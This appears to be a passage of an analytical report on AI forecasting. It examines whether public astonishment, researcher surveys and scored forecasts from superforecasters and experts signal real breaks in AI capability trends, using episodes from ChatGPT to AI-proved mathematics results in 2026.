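There are several reasons not to apply these results directly to AI. The participants had a series or a growth rate, or were following daily news of a single number, but most people have never seen a measured series of AI capability. Wagenaar and Timmers also told their students to assume that growth would continue unhindered. People forecasting AI have no such instruction, so someone who expects progress to slow because money or data will run out can give a low forecast without misjudging exponentials. Steady progress on an index such as ECI is also a straight line, so there is no curve to misjudge.

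The experiments also measured numerical errors, not surprise, and they did not compare steady growth with growth that suddenly sped up. They suggest that people will often be surprised when a trend is intact, but calculating a likelihood ratio also requires knowing how often people are surprised when a trend breaks.

### "Too fast" and "faster than expected"

Polls can measure surprise by asking people whether AI is developing faster than they expected. Asking whether it is developing too fast may measure worry instead, because people then compare its pace with the pace they would like.

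People can be concerned about the pace of AI progress without being surprised by it. Someone who predicted the current pace exactly may still think it reckless, while someone who never expected it may be delighted. Wiblin lists a statement, signed by more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies, that calls for an international effort to develop ways to manage the speed of AI development. The signatories have unusually good access to information about what is coming, so it would be odd to read their concern as a sign that they had failed to follow the trend.

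Growing worry also doesn't imply that progress has sped up. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, half of US adults said they were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. If people worry about how capable AI is, their worry can grow every year while capability rises at a constant rate.

A poll that asked whether AI had moved faster than expected would come closer to measuring surprise. But respondents would have to remember what they had expected, and hindsight bias distorts such memories. People with exponential growth bias might also answer "yes" every year. A high figure in one poll would therefore be weak evidence of a break, though a sharp rise between two polls with the same wording would be more informative. The best design would ask a sample of people for numerical forecasts before a release and survey them again afterwards.

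### ChatGPT and the effect of access

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, more than a million people signed up within days. For many, it was their first conversation with a capable language model. Developers had been able to use GPT-3 since 2020 and models from the newer GPT-3.5 family for much of 2022. OpenAI made ChatGPT by training a GPT-3.5 model further to hold a conversation, and put it on a free website.

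According to Wiblin, progress on the Epoch index was roughly constant from 2022 to 2024, so the public's astonishment does not correspond to a break in measured capability. It makes more sense as a reaction to access. People who knew chatbots only from customer service windows had good reason to be amazed, but they would have been about as amazed if OpenAI had put up the website a few months earlier or later, so the date of their surprise depended on when OpenAI decided to release the product.

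The extra training didn't break the capability trend, but it arguably made the model much more useful by making it easier to talk to, which benchmarks barely measure. A sudden change in how many people can use a technology matters a great deal for its effects on society, and forecasters of adoption could reasonably call it a break.

### DeepSeek and the falling cost of training

On 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors had been reading about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new reasoning model, R1, performed close to the best American ones. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million. If good models were suddenly that cheap, the world might need far fewer chips.

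Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that month in the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3's training cost was about what one should have expected. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came roughly a year after the American models used for comparison and was somewhat weaker, which he counted as another factor of two. A model that cost an eighth as much to train would therefore have been on trend. He put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, and an eighth of that is roughly DeepSeek's figure.

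Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports, so his estimate needs checking. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere, estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) puts the historical fall in the price of computing itself at around 30% a year. Together these imply that the cost of a given performance falls about fourfold a year, the same as Amodei's figure. The uncertainty is wide, but investors could have read the first estimate, which accounts for most of the fall, months before the crash.

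AI companies seldom publish what their models cost to train, so few people had seen the earlier values they would need to judge how fast costs were falling. This may explain the shock, even though people judge falling series relatively well in the laboratory.

Reasoning models had appeared only in September 2024, and Wiblin dates a real acceleration from then. R1 was free to use and displayed its reasoning, so on a more charitable reading, some of the public excitement may have been a late response to a change that had started four months earlier. This reading fits people who were impressed by the app better than it fits investors who sold Nvidia shares because of the training cost.

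### GPT-5 and the wrong comparison

Exponential growth bias implies that a model on trend will exceed people's expectations. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was on trend but disappointed people, so the bias cannot fully explain the public's reactions.

One likely reason is the name: GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and people expected the next whole number to mean a comparable leap. GPT-5 was a very large improvement on GPT-4. But OpenAI had released several models in between, including o3 in April 2025, and regular users compared GPT-5 with what they had been using that summer. Four months of progress on a steady trend is a modest step. The full gain since GPT-4 might have astonished people if it had arrived all at once.

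The mood stayed low into the autumn. Wiblin recalls that reasoning models seemed to generalise less than people had hoped, and that everyone found agents too unreliable to use. In December, Claude Opus 4.5 astonished programmers. Opinion had swung from one extreme to the other since August, while the Epoch index kept rising at the same rate. At least one of those reactions must have been a poor guide to the pace of progress, and judged by this index both were.

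### A speed-up that people took for a wall

The public can also miss a break. On the Epoch index, progress sped up during 2024. Todd reports that Epoch AI dates the faster trend from early 2024 and calls it ironic that people were saying at the time that pretraining was hitting a wall. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.) Wiblin dates the change to September 2024 and puts the new pace at two to three times the old one. The statistical case for a break and its date needs separate treatment, but on either date the acceleration began before talk of a wall peaked that November.

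That month the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Both reports may well have been accurate, but they concerned only pretraining, the best-known method. Much of the new progress came from reasoning models, so it was a mistake to conclude that AI as a whole was slowing down.

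The public could easily make this mistake because the early reasoning models were most impressive on hard mathematics, science and programming problems, and a person who used a chatbot to draft emails would have noticed little difference. The gap between insiders and everyone else remained in 2026. That spring, after the release of Claude Mythos, Todd wrote that most people were debating whether AI had hit a plateau while Silicon Valley was debating whether progress was exponential or faster.

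### How often public surprise goes with a break

| Episode | Public reaction | Measured progress |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Astonishment | Roughly constant rate |
| Talk of a wall, 2024 | Pessimism | Faster than before |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Shock at low costs | Costs near the existing decline |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Disappointment | On trend |
| Coding agents, December 2025 | Astonishment | Same rate as since September 2024 |

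In all three cases of astonishment or shock, the relevant measure was on or near its existing trend. The one acceleration in the table coincided with pessimism. Using public astonishment as an alarm for trend breaks would have produced three false alarms and missed the acceleration, unless the reaction to DeepSeek counts as detecting it four months late.

These are five famous episodes, not a random sample, and a single acceleration is too few to estimate how often the public notices one. The table also cannot give the rate of false alarms per release. Dozens of other models came out over these years without much public reaction, so a typical on-trend release does not astonish the public. But even if only a small share of ordinary releases cause astonishment, nearly all public astonishment may still occur without a break, because breaks are rare. In this small record, all of it did, with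 DeepSeek as the only doubtful case.

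## Researchers' surprise: surveys and personal accounts

Researchers ought to be harder to surprise than the public, because they have information that isn't in a trend line. Machine-learning researchers know which training methods are new and which have stalled. Specialists in a task that AI has just mastered know which problems in their field are hard and what a good solution looks like. Staff at AI laboratories have seen unreleased results. But knowing a field is different from forecasting it, and few researchers write down what they expect to happen and when.

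### Three surveys of machine-learning researchers

The main exception is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describe the first, from May and June 2016, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 352 replied. The main question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents also estimated when AI would reach a random selection from 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a good high school history essay.

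Some respondents gave the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Others gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The forecast date is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

AI Impacts repeated the survey with nearly identical questions in the summer of 2022 and again on a larger scale in the autumn of 2023.

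| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Machines better at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation automatable | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

(Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran another survey in 2019, but they reworded so many questions that AI Impacts considers much of it not directly comparable.)

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the first forecast as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. Six years had passed, so the forecast date had hardly moved. Over the next year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, it moved 13 years earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that the 32 narrower milestones moved only one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later.

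Researchers brought their main forecast forward by 13 years while the Epoch index was on trend, so the revision isn't evidence of a trend break. It may still have been sensible, since a person can learn from seeing ChatGPT that earlier progress mattered more than they had thought.

The forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents who were asked how likely the main event was by given years put it 34 years away, while those asked in what year it would reach given probabilities put it 17 years away. Respondents also put full automation of labour about 70 years later than machines doing every task, although the two descriptions are close to equivalent.

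Respondents to the 2016 and 2023 surveys also answered a more direct question about acceleration, which was whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time in the field. In 2016, 67% chose the second half and 10% the first. Most respondents in 2023 also chose the second half. But people who judge by the size of recent gains will give this answer even when the pace is steady. As with the polls discussed earlier, a change in the percentages would therefore be more informative than another majority.

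### How good were the forecasts?

In the year after ChatGPT's release, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the milestone forecasts with events in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The experts in the 2016 survey seemed to have done remarkably well. By Alexander's count, they dated six milestones too early and six too late. Only one result fell outside their 90% range, because they had been confident that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds by then. They predicted that AI would be able to write a high school essay in 2023, which is also when Alexander says it did.

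The 2022 forecasts looked terrible. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the experts had predicted and none arrived later, and eight of the nine were outside the 90% range. Some had been reached before the survey, such as an AI beating top professionals at poker, which happened in 2019 but which respondents expected in 2027. Alexander argues that possible confusion over questions about past achievements doesn't excuse the forecasts, because ChatGPT reached five milestones about three months after the survey closed, and the experts had predicted waits of four to ten years for these. The order in which the experts expected milestones to be reached also had almost no correlation with the actual order.

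Alexander suspects that the respondents were not really calculating dates. According to Platt's Law, named after Charles Platt, forecasters always put transformative AI about 30 years away. Similarly, a researcher might say "six years" to mean that a problem is hard but not hopeless. If the problem is solved in 2022, that answer looks prescient from someone surveyed in 2016 and foolish from someone surveyed in 2022, although both reasoned in the same way. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date slipped by three years, about halfway between the six-year slip this habit would produce and the zero slip of stable forecasts.

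However, the contrast between the surveys is weaker than it looks. Every milestone date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so none of them could be late in 2023. The same problem affects the 2016 score. All six early arrivals were milestones that the experts had dated to 2026, and another nine with that date were still open. The essay forecast also depends on how one combines the answers. Alexander gives 2023, but Grace and colleagues' average of the same responses is 2026. The failure that remains is on milestones that AI reached within months of the 2022 survey or had reached before it.

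An even balance of early and late forecasts can also hide a pattern. The blog Planned Obsolescence notes that after 2016, progress in games and robotics was slower than the experts had expected, while progress in language was faster. By 2023, prominent researchers were describing themselves as astonished. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, told a US Senate committee that systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had thought anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away, spoke of terror. For people with expectations like his, ordinary progress on the existing trend was enough to cause a shock. (Experts' forecasts on scored benchmark questions are a separate and better test.)

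### AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Lee had predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. He had studied the games AlphaGo played against a weaker professional the previous October and judged that version well enough, but he had no way to know how much the program would improve in five months. People who built Go programs were surprised too. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best, had guessed in 2014 that it would take about another ten years for a program to beat a top professional.

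Unlike most of the episodes so far, this one probably did include a jump in the measured series. Go ratings, like chess ratings, turn a difference in points into an expected score. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had won 494 of 495 games against other leading programs, and on the usual scale the gap $g$ that fits this result satisfies

$$10^{g/400}=\frac{494}{1}$$

which makes it nearly 1,100 points. With a gap of only 100 points, the stronger player would be expected to score 64%. It is hard to get from the earlier programs to AlphaGo by small steps.

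Whether this was a trend break depends on whether the ratings are plotted against dates or computing power. Grace and colleagues point out that game-playing programs had improved fairly regularly for decades. DeepMind brought far more staff and computing power to Go than the hobbyists and small companies that had written most earlier programs. That extra effort produces a jump in level when ratings are plotted against dates, but some of the jump would disappear if they were plotted against computing power. Coulom's guess was about dates, so the jump was real for his forecast in either case.

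The 2016 survey began less than two months after the match, and its Go milestone was harder: a program had to beat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. Grace and colleagues estimated that Lee had played perhaps 50,000 games and AlphaGo a hundred million, or 2,000 times as many. Respondents gave a program an even chance of reaching this milestone within 17.6 years. It is fair to distinguish skill from efficient learning, but an observer who always replaces a passed milestone with a harder one will never notice being wrong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains about this habit among sceptics. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalls that his colleagues of twenty years ago would have taken AI solving major mathematical problems as the time to panic.

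### Karpathy and the coding agents

Andrej Karpathy is a machine-learning researcher and an expert programmer, so his change of mind in late 2025 carries more weight than most. In October he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents did not yet work well enough and that fixing this would take about a decade. He had just written a small language-model project mostly by hand because he found agents little help with code so unlike the usual examples. In December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. By his account, he went from writing about 80% of his code himself in November to leaving about 80% to agents in December.

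A change this abrupt doesn't require an abrupt change in the models. Suppose a coding job has 20 steps, an error in any step ruins the job, and the error rate per step halves with each new model.

| Error rate per step | Chance of finishing the whole job |
|---|---|
| 8% | 19% |
| 4% | 44% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 1% | 82% |

A programmer who hands over a job only when the agent will probably finish it changes habits completely between the second model and the third, although the error rate halved then just as it did before and afterwards. On this account, Karpathy could have been right about agents in both October and December while progress stayed on trend, as the Epoch index suggests it did. His reversal is good evidence that agents had become useful for his work, which a broad index cannot establish, but it is little evidence that progress had sped up. It also doesn't settle his ten-year forecast,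 which was about agents that could replace a human colleague.

### Mathematicians in 2026

At the start of 2026, mathematicians who followed AI closely had a fairly low opinion of its abilities. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto put the models of the time at about the level of a contest problem, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. In February the blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted Fields Medalist Martin Hairer, who considered mathematics "quite safe" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. The blogger agreed but added that the state of the art could change quickly. A few months earlier, the blogger would have said that AI had yet to prove a new theorem.

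These may have been accurate descriptions of existing models, but they were poor forecasts. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be the same distance apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the announcement as shaking the mathematical world. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that many mathematicians considered it the most significant AI result up to then. Within a week, human researchers had adapted the method to disprove another major conjecture.

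Specialists reacted more strongly when the results reached their own field. In August, OpenAI released a batch of results that included one on a quantum computing problem Henry Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) wrote that he found the Erdős results cool and had not heard of the Jacobian conjecture before AI disproved it, but that this batch "hits home". Because such reactions depend on what a person cares about, growing distress in these accounts over time does not show that progress is accelerating.

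On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results at once. Aaronson (2026), in a post titled *The Mathocalypse*, calls it one of the biggest days in the history of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 major open problems to its model and considered 63% of the 372 it published fully solved. About 42% came with a complete certificate for the proof checker Lean.

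Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses over the next few days. Tim Santens had thought one of the results, a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu found that nearly all the major open problems in group theory, Wu's own field, seemed to be on the list. Wu had tried one of them many times with ChatGPT and got nowhere. Yet Wu also wrote of having expected such a day perhaps a year later than it came, whereas a reader of the first half of the account would guess an error of decades. Wu's account is one of the few that include a date, and it shows that reported astonishment can be a poor measure of forecast error.

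Part of the shock came from the timing of the release. The file names of the preprints Aaronson links to are dated from 23 September to 5 October, so the results accumulated over nearly two weeks before mathematicians saw them in one evening. Wu's failed attempts with ChatGPT, like Lee's study of AlphaGo's old games, involved a weaker system than the one that mattered. Some specialists had a warning. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish their own result because of rumours that an AI proof was coming.

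Even after October, expectations differed widely. In the 2023 survey, machine-learning researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, which includes the Riemann hypothesis, by about 2050. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that Terence Tao, one of the most prominent mathematicians working with AI, also named a date of around 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis, a month before Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's models proved it in November. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that a dinner guest asked Aaronson, the evening before that news, whether the proof was still several years off, and that he advised against being sure of such things any more. Tao's estimate was off by over 20 years and the guest's by only a few, but both would presumably have said they were surprised.

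A forecast error this large would be strong evidence of a break if the forecast had been based on measured progress, but the 2050 dates seem to have come from a sense of how hard the problem was. AI progress in mathematics may also have departed from its earlier trend during 2026, but checking this requires a series of comparable results from before and after, including the failures.

### A survey about careers

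*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey by three MIT researchers on how AI was affecting early-career mathematicians. 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions answered, almost all of them before the October release. About 70% thought their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and 9% thought it had risen. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) adds that 77% felt less motivated to do research and 76% expected more difficulty getting a permanent job.

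The survey measured career expectations, which are only somewhat related to surprise. A student who had foreseen the summer's results would have lowered their estimate before the summer, so a fall over two months suggests that many respondents had learned something new. They may have revised their view of AI, of how universities would respond to it, or of whether they would enjoy the work that remained, but the fall doesn't show which. The results are also hard to generalise. The questionnaire began as a small departmental project and spread from one university to another, so the people who felt most strongly may have been the most likely to answer.

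### Surprise at the answer and surprise at the solver

Multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ tables of numbers by the schoolbook method takes about $n^3$ steps. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method that takes about $n^{2.81}$, and researchers spent decades looking for the smallest possible exponent. Many came to believe it was 2. OpenAI's October release included a method with an exponent of 9/4, which was compatible with that belief because a faster method might still have existed. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method has a smaller exponent than 9/4.

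Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes two shocks. The first was that the exponent is 9/4. The second, which he found greater, was that an AI could prove any lower bound above 2. He had not expected this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture in computer science. The first shock was milder for him than for his colleagues because he had never shared their confidence that the exponent was 2, having seen no strong argument for it.

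Other results from the autumn show that the two kinds of surprise do not always occur together. Aaronson comments on his field's expectations in the October post and in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026).

| Question | What experts expected | What AI proved |
|---|---|---|
| Does randomness help a computer with very little memory? | No, with hardly any doubt | No |
| Is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, on the limits of quantum speedups, true? | Yes, for the most part | Yes |
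| Is the Unique Games Conjecture, on the limits of approximation, true? | Opinions differed | Yes |
| Can a quantum computer perform any operation efficiently, given the right lookup table? | No, for the most part | Yes |
| What is the exponent of matrix multiplication? | 2, according to many | 9/4 |

In the first two rows, only the solver could surprise anyone. In the last two, a human proof would have astonished the same people.

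The pace of AI progress doesn't affect the exponent, so the answer 9/4 is equally probable whether or not the AI trend broke, and the likelihood ratio for the answer alone is 1. Suppose a mathematician had given a 5% chance to the exponent being above 2 and, independently, a 1% chance to an AI settling the question by the end of 2026. The two surprisals are 4.3 and 6.6 bits, and the mathematician may well feel them as one shock of about 11 bits. If a trend break would have raised the chance of an AI solution from 1% to 5%, the likelihood ratio for a break is 5, and it would still be 5 if the exponent had turned out to be 2.

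An unexpected answer can even weaken the evidence. Most experts thought the quantum question in the table had a negative answer, so they had little reason to look hard for a positive one. When a problem stays open for years because people are searching in the wrong direction, it is easier than its age suggests. This objection applies less to Aaronson's second shock, because he had judged the lower bound hard to prove whatever its value. But his judgement, like Tao's date for the Riemann hypothesis, came from long experience of what human mathematicians find hard, and a problem they have failed to solve for decades may not be as hard for a machine.

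## Scored forecasts by superforecasters and subject experts

Probabilities recorded before an event avoid the hindsight bias that distorts later reports of surprise, and each one converts directly into surprisal. They also capture the views of people who expected the event, who have less reason to speak up afterwards.

In 2022, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, thought that AI experts had underestimated recent progress even more than professional forecasters had, but his evidence was mostly informal conversation. When experts entered numerical forecasts that summer and autumn, they seemed to do better than the professional forecasters. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt suspects that experts who agree to register a forecast are more likely to be right, and that people think harder about a number when money depends on it than about a casual remark.

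### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of problems from contests for strong high school students, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from high school to professional level. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions.

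The best score on MATH at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt was astonished that the forecasts were so high. He had expected the test to stay hard for years, and he thought it was wild that the implied path would reach 80% around 2028.

By 30 June 2022 the best score was 50.3%, so AI had made nearly four years of forecast progress in less than one. On MMLU the forecasters expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Results on the other two benchmarks, which tested vision, were closer to the forecasts, one a little above and one a little below.

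Percentages make it hard to see what pace of progress the forecasters assumed. The formula behind ECI suggests that the log-odds of the score, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, would be a better scale, because steady gains in capability produce equal steps on it.

| Date | Forecast from 2021 | Log-odds | Best score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | | | 6.9% | −2.6 |
| June 2022 | 12.7% | −1.9 | 50.3% | 0.0 |
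| June 2023 | 21% | −1.3 | 69.6% | 0.8 |
| June 2024 | 31% | −0.8 | | |
| End of 2024 | | | 94.8% | 2.9 |
| June 2025 | 52% | 0.1 | | |

(The last score is the result of a Metaculus question that Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, put to that site's forecasters.)

The forecast seems to accelerate when expressed in percentages, but in log-odds it is close to a straight line, rising by about 0.7 a year. Actual scores rose by 2.6 in log-odds in the first year and then by about 1.2 a year. On this benchmark, the result resembles a jump in scores followed by progress that was also faster than the forecasters assumed.

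The Hypermind forecasters had very little to extrapolate from, because MATH was only months old and few systems had been tested on it. Planned Obsolescence quotes its creators as finding that accuracy was "increasing very slowly with model size" and expecting that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Extending that trend would have produced lower forecasts than Hypermind's. One reader of Steinhardt's results suggested looking instead at how scores on other benchmarks changed soon after their release, such as LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

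The jump came from one model, Google's Minerva, which its developers had trained further on a large amount of mathematical text. They released it on 30 June, the day the forecasts came due. If they had released it a day later, the best score on that date would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

The rewards were small, about $20 per question for the average participant, and Hypermind's software limited how wide some forecasts could be. Steinhardt therefore looked at a separate forecast without those limits, which he had commissioned for around $2,500 from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI. Samotsvety had forecast the best MATH score in 2026, and 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile of that distribution, so lack of effort doesn't explain the miss.

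In July 2022, Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did fine on MATH but missed badly on MMLU again. Their median forecast for MMLU in July was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing systems would give 74.2%. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%. Here the forecasters do seem to have neglected available evidence.

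*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the contest as showing that both AI experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress, and that researchers had improved by the second year. But the first-year evidence on experts consisted of Steinhardt's conversations and his own published reaction, so the improvement may partly reflect a change in the evidence from remarks to forecasts.

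### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger test began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over five months they answered 172 forecasting questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities for four AI results. The table shows these probabilities converted into surprisal.

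| Result | Superforecasters | Surprisal | Experts | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 3.4 bits | 21.4% | 2.2 bits |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 3.8 bits | 25% | 2.0 bits |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 2.3 bits | 43.5% | 1.2 bits |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 5.4 bits | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |

QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading contest for high school students, and AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025. The benchmark figures are better for comparing the two groups than for judging either one alone, because the probability of a score depends on how wide a range of scores counts as a match.

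The Olympiad figures measure surprise relative to what people knew in 2022. An observer who had kept up would have been much less surprised by the medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that AI systems were already performing at this level. In May 2025, for example, Google announced that its Deep Think system could solve a medium-hard problem from that year's US olympiad. The 5.4 bits therefore cover three years of developments, most of them public before the contest.

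Even in 2022, some superforecasters underestimated AI progress because they were not following it closely. In the tournament's first round, they put the 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 at 55%, only 5 points above Minerva's recent score. Steinhardt says this was because they failed to predict Minerva, perhaps because they ran out of time, and that the experts may have done better simply because they heard about it before the deadline. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the later round.

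Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but across all 38 tournament questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. A general habit of expecting too little change can't explain the participants' errors on AI, because they expected too much progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and their median forecasts for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 were at least 30 times too high.

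### A rule that extends the trend

The Forecasting Research Institute also scored two mechanical rules on the same questions, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts beat a sample of educated members of the public by a wide margin, but they beat neither rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

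This comparison serves as a control. The trend may have broken if the trend rule misses in the same direction as the people, but if the rule is accurate where they go wrong, the problem is with the people. Grace and colleagues had already cited a long-running study in which political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They still saw some hope for AI forecasting because progress in several areas had been regular enough for experts to use.

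But the pooled result does not show how the rule did on the AI questions. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suit a mechanical rule. A rule could do well enough on those to keep its overall lead despite doing badly on the few AI benchmarks.

Two simple calculations show how uncertain the performance of trend extrapolation on AI could be. GPT-3 scored 44% on MMLU in September 2020, and the best score in June 2022 was 67.5%. A straight line through these points reaches about 81% in June 2023, which is below the actual 86.4% but much closer to it than Hypermind's forecast of 72.5%. On MATH, a line from 6.9% in January 2021 to Minerva's 50.3% in June 2022 reaches about 80% a year later, which is 10 points too high. A line drawn the day before Minerva came out would have been flat and 63 points too low. When a new benchmark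 has only two or three measurements, extending the trend can give very different forecasts depending on when the line is drawn.

### Metaculus and the direction of the errors

In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved. To test for bias, Open Philanthropy (2023) looked at where each result fell in the crowd's forecast distribution. If the forecasts are unbiased, a tenth of the results should fall in each tenth of the distribution.

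The pooled results showed no evidence of bias, but separating them by subject revealed that the crowd had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated both computing power and the number of research papers. Forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, but by no more than chance could explain.

The crowd overestimated computing power and publication counts, which have also tended to grow exponentially. If it had simply failed to grasp compound growth, it should have underestimated these too. This argument is not conclusive, because some of the questions were poor measures of AI progress. Several concerned the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and paper counts over six months may depend on conference deadlines. The forecasts also scored only a little better than assigning equal probability to every value in the allowed range, and worse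 than Metaculus forecasts usually do.

In 2023, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper reviewed much of this record on Planned Obsolescence. They concluded that language models had surprised researchers, superforecasters and most other people in 2022 and 2023, though researchers were getting better at predicting benchmarks. They expected further surprises because forecasters were underestimating how much companies would spend. Participants in the persuasion tournament had predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost roughly $100 million to $180 million, while Cotra thought the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025.

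If Cotra was right about spending, forecasters can correctly judge how test scores rise with computing power and still underestimate capability, because they underestimate how much computing power companies will use. As with AlphaGo, some of an apparent break in the trend would then disappear once scores were plotted against computing power.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The persuasion tournament collected forecasts once. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a successor that surveys experts, superforecasters and the general public every month, so researchers can see how each group's forecasts change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the panel's size as more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters.

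In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within a few weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

However, the test was very small. A reader commented that it had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, a score of 33% has a 95% interval from about 15% to 58%. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more only about one time in 20, so the forecast was probably too low, but the size of the error is very uncertain.

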